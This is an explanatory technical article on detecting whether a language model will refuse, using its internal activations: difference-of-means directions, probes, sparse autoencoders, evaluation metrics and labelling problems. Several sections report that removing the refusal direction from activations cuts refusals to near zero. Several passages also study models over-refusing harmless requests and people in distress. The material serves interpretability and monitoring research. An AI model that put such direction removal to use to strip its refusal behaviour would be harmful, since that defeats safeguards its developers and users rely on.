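# Detecting refusal in a language model's activations: difference-of-means directions, trained classifiers and sparse-autoencoder features

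## What a refusal detector reads in a language model

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests and answer the rest. A model asked for the health benefits of yoga writes a list, but if asked for a defamatory article about a politician, it will probably reply with a sentence that starts "I cannot". The model processes the whole prompt before it begins its reply, and the numbers it computes while doing so differ, on average, between requests it goes on to refuse and requests it goes on to answer. A refusal detector is a small function that uses some of these numbers to predict whether the model will refuse.

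Some people build these detectors as alarms that need little compute. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), from the security company Zenity, describes classifiers of this general kind running alongside AI agents to catch malicious input before the agents act. Others use detectors to study how refusal arises inside a model and why models also refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Both uses require access to the model's internals, so most experiments use openly downloadable models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

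### One vector per token and layer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises the list. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network called an MLP processes the result, and the model adds both outputs to the list it already had:

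$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

$h^{(l)}$ is the list for one token after layer $l$. It is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so information about the prompt must pass through it to reach later layers. This makes the stream the natural place to look for signs of refusal. Its value for one token after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

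Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, has 28 layers, and each layer outputs a list of 2,048 numbers for each token. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) saved the last prompt token's activations at 29 depths (the embedding and the output of each layer), which comes to 59,392 numbers per question. A detector typically uses only one of those 29 lists.

No single number in the row has a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for a refusal direction, which is a vector in the same space as the activation and may draw on all 2,048 coordinates.

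### Which token and which layer

Each token in these models attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Activations in the middle of a request therefore carry no information about the words that follow, so a detector meant to cover the whole request has to read activations near the end of the prompt.

"The end" can mean two positions, because chat software wraps each request in a template. The template adds a few tokens after the user's text to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call these post-instruction tokens in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A detector can read the activations at the last token of the user's own text (the last instruction token) or at the last token of the whole prompt, right before the model produces its first word.

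What a detector picks up depends on which token's activations it reads. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the last instruction token group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last prompt token group mainly by whether the model refuses. Consistent with this, all three of their models refused less often when they left out the template tokens after harmful instructions. Refusal rates fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3 8B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2 7B, though some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt format.

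*EmoRSS* (2026) compared the two positions using a separate classifier for each at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In the early and middle layers, the classifiers for both positions predicted refusal about equally well. From layer 15 onwards in Llama and layer 18 onwards in Qwen, those for the last prompt token did better at every layer, by a growing margin. The last prompt token is the usual choice for predicting refusals, but some production monitors combine many tokens. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post that previewed the paper by Arditi and colleagues, reports that another token at the end of the instruction works better for some models.

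In the standard picture, which the same post describes, early layers mostly represent individual words, middle layers build up more abstract properties of the text, and the last layers convert the result into a prediction of the next word. A property like "this is a request to refuse" should therefore be easiest to find in the middle layers, after the model has assembled the meaning of the request and before its activations mainly represent the wording of the reply.

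Measurements roughly support this. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) trained classifiers at each layer on prompts from five tasks, such as translation. The classifiers could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer, because each task had its own stock phrasing, while refusal behaviour was easiest to detect in the middle layers. David and Fomin read activations at about two thirds of the model's depth. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), "sorry" was the top prediction in none of 17 refusals at layer 18, 14 at layer 22 and all 17 by layer 23. The word's appearance does not show where in the model the refusal is determined, a limitation stated in the paper.

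Kazei is a difficult case because the refusal signal was strongest at layer 28 in Qwen and Llama, which is the end of the Qwen model. In Gemma it peaked earlier, at layer 19. The models were refusing factual questions they could not answer, and these refusals may behave differently from refusals of harmful requests. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens that scored highest along the detector's direction were all versions of "as". A detector that reads activations this late may be picking up little more than the first word of the reply.

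### From vector to decision

Arditi and colleagues give an example of each kind of request. Gemma 7B answered "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health" with a list. Llama-3 8B refused to write an article claiming that a U.S. president is addicted to heroin. Suppose that one model receives both requests and, to keep the arithmetic short, that its activations have three coordinates instead of thousands. The numbers that follow are invented.

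The yoga request produces the activation $h = (1, 4, -0.5)$ at the last prompt token of the chosen layer, and the article request produces $(2, 3.5, 1.5)$. The detector's direction is $u = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, a vector of length one. Projecting an activation onto the direction means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up, and the result is the score:

- Yoga: $0.6 \times 1 + 0 \times 4 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = 0.2$
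- Article: $0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times 3.5 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 2.4$

The second coordinate is the largest in both activations, but it doesn't affect the score because the direction gives it no weight. With a threshold of 1.5, the detector predicts that the model will answer the yoga request and refuse the article request. Some thresholds are easy to interpret. Zhao and colleagues score an activation by how much more it resembles the average refused harmful request than the average accepted harmless one, so a score above zero means the activation is closer to the refused group. They acknowledge that zero may not be the best threshold, because the groups overlap.

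Two requests say little about a detector. Take eight: four that the model refuses, with scores 2.4, 1.9, 1.6 and 0.9, and four that it answers, with scores 1.7, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The true positive rate is the share of refused requests that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of answered requests that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
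|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 1.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) compares detectors without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores above a randomly chosen answered one. The example has 16 such pairs, and the refused request scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Scoring at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

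Accuracy can overstate how well a detector works when one class is larger. Kazei's data for Qwen contain 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers, so a detector that never predicts a refusal would be right 73.2% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5. The actual detector had an AUROC of 0.944.

AUROC also doesn't measure how a detector performs at the threshold somebody will use. *RISA* (2026) trained refusal classifiers on different amounts of data and applied a threshold of 0.70 throughout. A classifier for Qwen2.5-3B with 296 training prompts and one for Llama-3.2-3B with 119 both had an AUROC of 0.96. The Qwen classifier caught 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless ones, while the Llama classifier caught 88% and wrongly flagged 9%. Even the best Qwen classifier, with an AUROC of 0.98, flagged one harmless prompt in ten, which is too many for a consumer product. For this reason,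 David and Fomin also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) supplements AUROC with the share of harmful prompts that detectors catch when set to the same false-alarm rate.

### Training data, shifted data and spurious cues

All these figures depend on which prompts were in the test. Researchers fit a detector on training data and measure it on test data that they held back. If they split one collection of prompts at random, the two parts share sources, topics and phrasing, so the test is easy. Shifted data means test prompts from a different source or in a different style. David and Fomin test on shifted data by leaving one of 13 benchmark datasets out of training and testing on it, then they repeat with another.

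Detectors can be much less accurate on prompts from sources they weren't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained detectors of malicious prompts, a target related to refusal but not the same, on the activations of several models. For Llama-3.1-8B, one detector correctly classified 99.5% of held-out prompts from its training sources, but only 41.7% of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests it hadn't been trained on. Since AdvBench contains only harmful requests, 41.7% is the true positive rate at one fixed threshold, and the detector as trained would miss most such requests. This result doesn't show whether the detector still scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones. If it does, a new threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

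A detector that fails like this has often learned a spurious cue, a property that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the detector is meant to find. Wang and colleagues tested for such cues by replacing the harmful words in malicious prompts and keeping the sentence form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A detector for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions, still flagged about four fifths of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench prompts as malicious, which shows that it had largely learned the form of AdvBench's sentences.

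All 147 of the Qwen refusals in Kazei were answers to questions about events after the model's training data ends. Nearly every such question names a year, so a detector could do well just by spotting recent years. Kazei therefore trained classifiers on the question text alone and credited the detector only with its improvement over them. The detector was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. The difference was 9.6 points within the questions about recent events, which all fall after the training cutoff, so the cutoff can't separate refusals from wrong answers. This control is easy to run, and a detector's accuracy is hard to interpret without it.

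### Four detectors, three questions

Most work on refusal uses one of four kinds of detector. One is the difference-of-means direction, which runs from the average activation of one class to that of the other. The score is an activation's projection onto this direction. Arditi and colleagues computed one from only 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

A logistic-regression probe learns a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum predicts the training prompts' labels as well as possible. The weights also form a direction, but it is usually not the difference-of-means direction. In Kazei's data, the two are 63 degrees apart.

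A nonlinear probe replaces the single weighted sum with a more flexible function of the activation, such as a small neural network. It can draw a curved boundary between the classes, which helps if no flat boundary separates them. If a flat boundary would work, the added flexibility makes it easier for the probe to memorise its training data.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The SAE in Kazei uses 50 out of 32,768 features. Its training doesn't use refusal labels, so the researcher has to find a feature that is active on refused requests and use its strength as the score.

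Three questions apply to each detector. The first is whether its score separates refused from answered requests on test prompts like those in training, and the second is whether it still does so on shifted data. The third is whether the model itself uses what the detector reads, so that adding the direction to the activations while the model runs (steering), or taking it out (a removal test), changes whether the model refuses. A detector can succeed at one and fail at another, because a score can separate the classes through a cue that is absent from the next dataset, or through a by-product of the computation that has no influence on the reply. For example, Kazei found that in Qwen's last layer, a probe fitted to the activations before the model's final rescaling step separated refusals from wrong answers as accurately as one fitted after it, but had half the effect when used for steering.

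## Harmful requests and actual refusals as training labels

To fit a detector, researchers first sort the training prompts into two groups, either by whether the request is harmful or by whether the model refuses it. For harm labels, they put requests from a collection such as AdvBench in one group and ordinary instructions in the other, regardless of how the model responds. For refusal labels, they have to run the model on the prompts and decide which of its replies are refusals.

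Harm labels are easier to obtain than labels of actual refusals, and many "refusal directions" are computed from harm labels alone. The refusal direction in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) is the mean activation of 450 AdvBench prompts minus that of 450 ordinary instructions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses much the same subtraction but calls the result a harmfulness direction. Both papers credit the method to Arditi and colleagues. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) describes its direction more cautiously, as a "refusal-linked" contrast between harmful and benign prompts, partly because the benign prompts also differ in form.

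### Four kinds of prompt

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with these invented results:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless request | 5 | 95 |

We can use all 200 prompts to compare the table's rows, using harm labels, or its columns, using refusal labels. The two sets of labels differ on only 15 prompts. Five are harmless requests that the model refused, perhaps because of an alarming word, as in "how to kill the lights in my room", and the other ten are harmful requests that it answered. Kazei's questions about recent events also belong in the cell for harmless requests that the model refused.

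Harm labels do not distinguish the 90 harmful requests the model refused from the 10 it answered. Refusal labels group those 90 with the 5 harmless requests it refused. They also mix different kinds of refusal, such as the harmful-content and self-reference refusals that *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) treats separately.

A detector that measured only harm, and did so perfectly, would still score well as a refusal detector on these 200 prompts. It would classify 185 of them correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.93. It would misclassify the other 15, which are the harmless prompts the model refused and the harmful ones it complied with.

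The directions can also be hard to distinguish. Suppose that a harmful request adds a vector $H$ to the activation and that a coming refusal adds a vector $R$. Subtracting the class means then gives:

$$d_{\text{harm labels}} = H + (p - q)R \qquad d_{\text{refusal labels}} = R + (s - t)H$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses (0.90 and 0.05), while $s$ and $t$ are the shares of refused and answered requests that are harmful (90/95 and 10/105). Both $p-q$ and $s-t$ are about 0.85. If $H$ and $R$ have equal length and are at right angles, the two labellings produce directions only 9 degrees apart, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model has a single signal for harmfulness and refusal. With equal numbers of prompts in all four cells, both differences are zero, and the same model yields directions 90 degrees apart. Real activations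 may not combine this simply, but the example shows why the 15 prompts that are harmful but answered, or harmless but refused, matter so much.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues collected prompts for all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and two other collections, ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse from XSTest. They found that activations group by harm at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last prompt token. Their evidence is that answered harmful prompts and refused harmless ones changed groups between the two tokens, although in Llama-2 they did so only in the later layers.

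A harm detector built from activations at the last instruction token correctly classified 100% of the refused harmless prompts for Llama-2, 91.6% for Qwen2 and 78.5% for Llama-3. On harmful prompts that the model had answered, the detector's accuracy was 93.9% for Llama-2 but only 54.6% for Qwen2 and 59.3% for Llama-3. Qwen2 and Llama-3 may answer some harmful requests because they don't detect the harm, or some of the dataset's harm labels may be debatable. Either way, the idea that a model detects harm and answers anyway fits Llama-2 much better than the other two.

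Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The first is the mean activation for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones, taken at the last instruction token. The second is the mean for refused prompts minus the mean for answered ones, taken at the last prompt token. In Llama-2 the cosine similarity between them averages about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This comparison changes both the labels and the token, so it can't show which of the two matters. In *HARC* (2026), both directions come from the same harmful and harmless prompts, and only the token differs. Harm is also hard to measure at the last instruction token, because that token is often an ordinary word that varies from prompt to prompt. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token itself explained the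 harm direction's scores in 71 of 75 runs.

Steering provides better evidence. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for a task where the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

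For harmless requests, the unsteered model answers "No". When the harmfulness direction was added in Qwen2, the answers began to switch to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The reported results for the other models are similar.

Zhao and colleagues summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that "No" is not a refusal in this task, because it answers the question instead of declining to. The reader argued that if steering along the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it is failing to produce refusals, which perhaps undermines the claim that the direction mediates refusal. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers. They described "refusal direction"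 as a functional name for something that makes the model output whichever words of refusal fit the context, and accepted that this may be shallower than a true refusal. The reader then asked what would happen if the prompt didn't ask for one of two words. They expected a mixture of declining and answering "No", but offered no results.

The reader granted that the objection leaves the harmfulness result standing, but it does weaken the other half of the test. The model already answers "No" to harmless requests, so its answer would also stay "No" if the refusal direction had no effect on this task. Subtracting the direction tended to turn "No" into an affirmative answer, which is stronger evidence of an effect. That would fit a direction that moves the model between negative and affirmative openings, which is narrower than a decision to refuse.

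Later work on other models supports the separation. In the multilingual model of *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal were nearly at right angles in every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. (Sparse autoencoders may also have separate features for harm and refusal.)

The harm and refusal directions can be distinct even though the harm signal feeds into refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations within 42 matched pairs of requests and measured how much of the refusal response moved with them. In OLMo-3-7B, swapping a wider set of moral directions changed refusal about as much as swapping a single harm direction. Refusal in that model therefore depends partly on a harm signal, although about three quarters of its causal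 input lay outside the moral directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on broader moral content.

### Predicting refusals of people in distress

If every test prompt is harmless, a detector can't score well just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test, using social-media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Few if any of the posts ask for help with anything harmful, but some models refuse to respond to them.

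The researchers computed the direction from activations at the last prompt token of 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing instructions about suicide and self-harm. In all six open models, it separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. They then used the same score, from the middle layer of each model, to predict which posts the model had refused. Each cell below gives the AUROC for explicit refusals, then for any refusal, which also includes replies that only refer the person elsewhere or offer only generic sympathy.

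| Model | Reddit posts | SH-Detection | X-Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.84 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | 0.94 / 0.90 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | – / 0.83 | – / 0.49 | – |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | – | – |

A dash means that the model refused fewer than 20 posts. The two results for gpt-oss-20b are based on only 22 and 20 refusals, so they are weak evidence. Llama and Phi refused far more often, and for them a direction built without refusal labels predicts actual refusals of a kind that wasn't in its training data.

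The formula for harm labels may explain this. Phi refused 95% of held-out harmful instructions and Llama refused 87%, so the difference between the harmful and harmless means would contain most of any refusal signal. Another possible reason is that posts more closely resembling harmful requests might score higher on harm and be refused more often. Goel and colleagues note that their results don't establish that the models interpret the posts as harmful requests.

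The removal test supports a causal role for the direction. On a sample of Reddit posts enriched with refused ones, removing the direction from Llama's activations reduced refusals from 34.0% to 0.3%, while removing a random direction reduced them only to 30.9%. In Phi, explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, but softer refusals rose slightly, from 15.6% to 18.1%. This matches the AUROCs, which are consistently lower for "any refusal" than for explicit refusal. The direction seems to capture explicit refusals such as "I can't help with that" better than the model's other ways of not engaging. Removing it also raised the share of Llama's replies flagged for at least one risk from 48.2% to 71.9%.

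### Models that reason before they answer

All of these detectors read activations before the model writes anything. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their reply, and the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in another. To study this variation, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) sampled five reasoning traces per prompt and five replies per trace from four open models, including gpt-oss-20b, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*

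In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a request about identity theft led to refusals after three of five reasoning traces and full answers after the other two. The first sentence of the trace often determined the outcome. The model refused every time the trace opened with "someone is asking me how to" commit the crime, but nearly always complied when it opened with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome tended to settle gradually over the trace. When the same prompt can lead to either outcome, a detector applied at the end of the prompt can at best estimate the probability of a refusal.

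This makes labelling harder because a prompt no longer has a single outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues labelled a prompt as refused if at least 80% of its 25 replies were clear refusals and as answered if at least 80% were clear answers, and they discarded the rest. For the traces, they kept a prompt-trace pair only if all five replies agreed. They then computed one difference of means from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from all the tokens of the trace.

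The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which the paper interprets as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. Part of the difference between them may have other causes. Prompts with mixed outcomes can enter the trace data but not the prompt data. Traces also contain the model's written reasoning, which in gpt-oss-20b can include a statement that the request is disallowed, so the trace direction may partly reflect a decision the model has already written down.

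Removing either direction lowered refusal rates in all four models. In the Llama-based model, removing the trace direction lowered the rate from 38.7% to 0.4%, and removing the prompt direction lowered it to 10.1%. Removing the trace direction also typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%, so that direction does not cleanly isolate refusal.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

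The simplest way to label refusals is phrase matching. Zhao and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of a list of common phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot". This takes little compute and is easy to check, but a list that includes "sorry" would count "I'm sorry you're going through this" as a refusal. Phrase matching would also miss refusals that contain no stock phrase. For example, one model in the reasoning study responded to a request about illegal firearms by discussing law and ethics "instead of providing methods".

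The alternative is to have another language model judge the reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme in which a judge decides whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

A low score can therefore mean that the model refused or that it tried to help but gave a vague answer. The judge's instructions also count a reply with no useful specifics as a refusal. A detector trained on these labels might learn to predict unhelpful replies as well as refusals.

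Goel and colleagues instead used a judge with explicit categories, which shows how much the results depend on the definition of refusal. Phi-4-mini explicitly refused 139 of the Reddit posts, but the count rises to 323 under the "any refusal" definition. The same detector's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.74 when the definition changes.

Judges also make mistakes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports a human check of 600 of its judge's labels. The humans agreed with 92.5% of them, and the judge's F1 score for refusals, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.835. These figures imply 45 disagreements and about 114 replies that both the judge and the humans labelled as refusals. Most of the disagreements were false refusals, so at least one in six of the replies that the judge labelled as refusals was an answer.

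What such errors do to a detector depends on whether they are random. Let $\alpha$ be the share of labelled refusals that are really answers and $\beta$ the share of labelled answers that are really refusals. If the mislabelled prompts otherwise look like the rest of their true class, the difference of means shrinks by a factor of $1 - \alpha - \beta$ but keeps its direction. The AUROC suffers more visibly when the test labels contain the same errors:

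$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1 - \alpha - \beta)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With error rates like those in the human check, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would appear to score between 0.82 and 0.85. Small differences between detectors evaluated with different judges are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better. The AUROCs in the paper that reports the human check avoid this problem, because they measure detection of harm using the dataset's labels.

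Systematic errors are worse because they change the direction. If a phrase list counts sympathetic replies as refusals, the refused group will contain many prompts from distressed people, and the difference of means will shift towards whatever distinguishes those prompts. Testing won't reveal this if the same phrase list labels the test data, because the detector's repeated mistakes will be scored as correct.

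## The difference of class means as a detector

Once the training prompts are labeled, the simplest detector needs only the average activation of each class. A researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs the model on the prompts in both classes, and saves one activation per prompt.

### From two averages to a decision

With $n_1$ refused and $n_0$ answered prompts, the class means are

$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{refused}} h_i \qquad \mu_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{answered}} h_i$$

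Subtracting them gives the difference of means, and dividing by its length gives a direction of length one. The score of a new activation is its projection onto that direction:

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0 \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert} \qquad s(h) = u \cdot h$$

The detector predicts a refusal if the score is above a threshold $t$. The default choice is the midpoint of the two projected means:

$$t = \frac{u \cdot \mu_1 + u \cdot \mu_0}{2}$$

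Suppose the refused prompts average $(2.1, 4, 1.3)$ and the answered ones $(0.9, 4, -0.3)$. The difference is $(1.2, 0, 1.6)$, which has length 2, so $u = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the same direction as in the earlier example. The class means project to 2.3 and 0.3, so their midpoint is 1.3. The yoga request scored 0.2 and the article request 2.4, so the detector classifies both correctly. A score of zero has no special meaning here, since even the answered prompts average 0.3.

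The midpoint rule is the same as asking which class mean is nearer, because

$$\lVert h - \mu_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert h - \mu_1 \rVert^2 = 2\lVert d \rVert\,(s(h) - t)$$

The left side is positive when the activation lies closer to the refused mean, and the right side is positive when the score exceeds the threshold.

The midpoint works well as a threshold if the classes are equally common and their scores spread equally widely. Chat services probably answer far more requests than they refuse, so the midpoint is a poor threshold for an alarm. Suppose the scores in the example follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each class. The AUROC is then 0.96, but if only 50 of 1,000 prompts lead to refusals, the midpoint catches about 45 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. The threshold with the highest accuracy is 2.24, which catches only about 26 refusals but raises only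 about 7 false alarms.

Researchers can instead tune the threshold according to how harmful a miss and a false alarm would be. They need held-out prompts for this, because the training prompts helped determine the direction and so look better separated than new ones. Tuning also takes more data than computing an AUROC. Goel and colleagues checked their directions on 39 harmful and 39 harmless held-out instructions. That is enough to show that the ranking is good but too few to set a false positive rate of 1%, because a single harmless instruction is 2.6% of its class.

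### How the refusal direction was selected

Arditi and colleagues used differences of means to find refusal directions in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers had already used the method to find directions for truth and sentiment. Arditi and colleagues trained on 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They also set aside 32 validation instructions per class, taking the harmful ones from HarmBench.

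"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computes a difference of means for every layer and every template token after the instruction, instead of choosing one layer and token in advance. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions.

They compared the candidates using a quick measure of refusal. Each model family starts its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", so they added up the probabilities of these tokens at the start of the reply and took the log-odds of the total. For each candidate, they recorded how far this measure fell on harmful validation prompts when they removed the candidate from the activations, and how high it rose on harmless ones when they added it.

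The chosen direction was the candidate whose removal lowered the measure most, among those that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to induce refusal, removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. The last condition was meant to exclude directions that merely encode an opening word such as "I" or "As". Kazei's direction for Qwen, which mostly promoted versions of "as", would have failed this condition because it came from the final layer.

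The selected token position and layer varied a lot between models. The direction came from the last prompt token in nine of the 13 models, but from the fifth token from the end in both Llama-3 models. The chosen layer was 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The directions also differed in how strongly they induced refusal when added to harmless prompts. The Llama-3 8B direction produced average log-odds of 7.7, which corresponds to near-certain refusal. The Llama-3 70B direction produced 0.13, or a probability of about 53%, and so only just met the condition.

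None of these criteria measures how well the scores separate the two classes. The procedure selects directions that change behaviour, so their later success at changing behaviour is partly a result of the selection. This doesn't invalidate the main results, because Arditi and colleagues tested the selected directions on separate prompts. But the results describe the best of many differences of means, and a difference of means at an arbitrary layer may do much worse.

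A fair comparison with a trained probe therefore has to search for the best probe in the same way. If a researcher compares the best of 160 differences of means with one logistic-regression probe from a fixed layer, the probe may do worse only because nobody looked for its best layer. The researcher should train a probe at each of the 160 positions and select among them with the same validation prompts and criterion. If the question is about detection, that criterion should be a detection measure such as AUROC.

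In Goel and colleagues' tests on Phi-4-mini, which of two layers gave the stronger refusal direction depended on whether they removed the direction or added it. They first used a direction from layer 16, then repeated the tests with one from layer 21, where the generic harmful and harmless instructions were furthest apart. On the Reddit posts, removing the layer-16 direction lowered refusals of any kind from 35.3% to 18.6%, and removing the layer-21 direction lowered them to 9.3%. When they added the directions to a model that had been given clinical guidance, refusals rose from 1.0% to 44.5% with layer 16 and to 16.5% with layer 21.

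The refusal measure can also lead to a poor choice of direction. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, point out that it would count a reply beginning "I can do that!" towards refusal, but not "Here's why I cannot help". They instead compare activations, without using the model's output, and select the candidate that makes harmless activations most similar to harmful ones when added and harmful activations most similar to harmless ones when removed. They report steering results comparable to those of the original procedure, including for models that an adversary has made refuse everything.

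If a model refuses every prompt, harmful and harmless requests have the same refusal rate, so the refusal component in the earlier formula for harm labels cancels. The subtraction may still find a direction in such a model, but that direction can't be the difference between refusing and answering.

### Few examples and a worst-case guarantee

The difference of class means is attractive mainly because it requires only two averages and no training procedure. It can still overfit, because the direction consists of thousands of numbers estimated from the training prompts. Suppose that the activations have 2,048 coordinates that vary independently, and that 128 prompts per class are labeled at random. The projected class means of the training prompts would then lie about 5.7 standard deviations apart. The detector would separate those prompts almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new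 ones.

If the classes really do differ, though, a modest number of prompts can be enough to find the direction. Let $V$ be the variance of the activations within a class, summed over all coordinates and assumed equal in both classes. The cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the one that unlimited data would give is then roughly

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{V}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{n_1} + \dfrac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

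where $d$ is the true difference. Suppose activations typically lie twice as far from their class mean as the two means lie from each other. With 128 prompts per class, the estimate is about 14 degrees off. With eight per class it is 45 degrees off, which is poor but still far from random in a space of thousands of dimensions.

A theorem also supports the method, though for steering rather than detection. Nora Belrose proved it in *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal* (2023), a post on the blog of the research group EleutherAI. Suppose a model reads a concept from its activations $h$ with a linear function $\eta(h) = \beta \cdot h + \alpha$, and a researcher wants to increase $\eta(h)$ without knowing $\beta$. The researcher has labels, but they may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept, such as harm instead of refusal. The theorem assumes only that $\eta$ predicts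 these labels better than any constant. It measures error with a convex loss, such as the usual one for logistic regression, that never increases as a prediction moves towards the correct label.

Under this assumption, $\beta \cdot d$ must be positive. Suppose instead that the average reading in class 1 were no higher than in class 0. Replacing every reading with its class average can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this moves each class's reading towards the correct label or leaves it unchanged. The resulting constant guess does at least as well as $\eta$, which contradicts the assumption.

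Adding a vector $au$ to the activation changes the reading by $a(\beta \cdot u)$. Moving along the difference of means $d$ therefore raises the reading for every $\beta$ that the assumption allows, so the sign is certain even when $\beta$ is unknown. For any other direction, some allowed $\beta$ makes the reading fall. For example, if $d = (1, 0)$ and $\beta$ is proportional to $(1, -3)$, a step along $d$ raises the reading, but a step along $(0.8, 0.6)$ lowers it, because $0.8 - 1.8 = -1$.

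Even for steering, the guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size, since $\beta$ can be arbitrarily small. It also requires the exact class means and a linear readout, but a real model passes the edited activation through further nonlinear layers before it produces a word.

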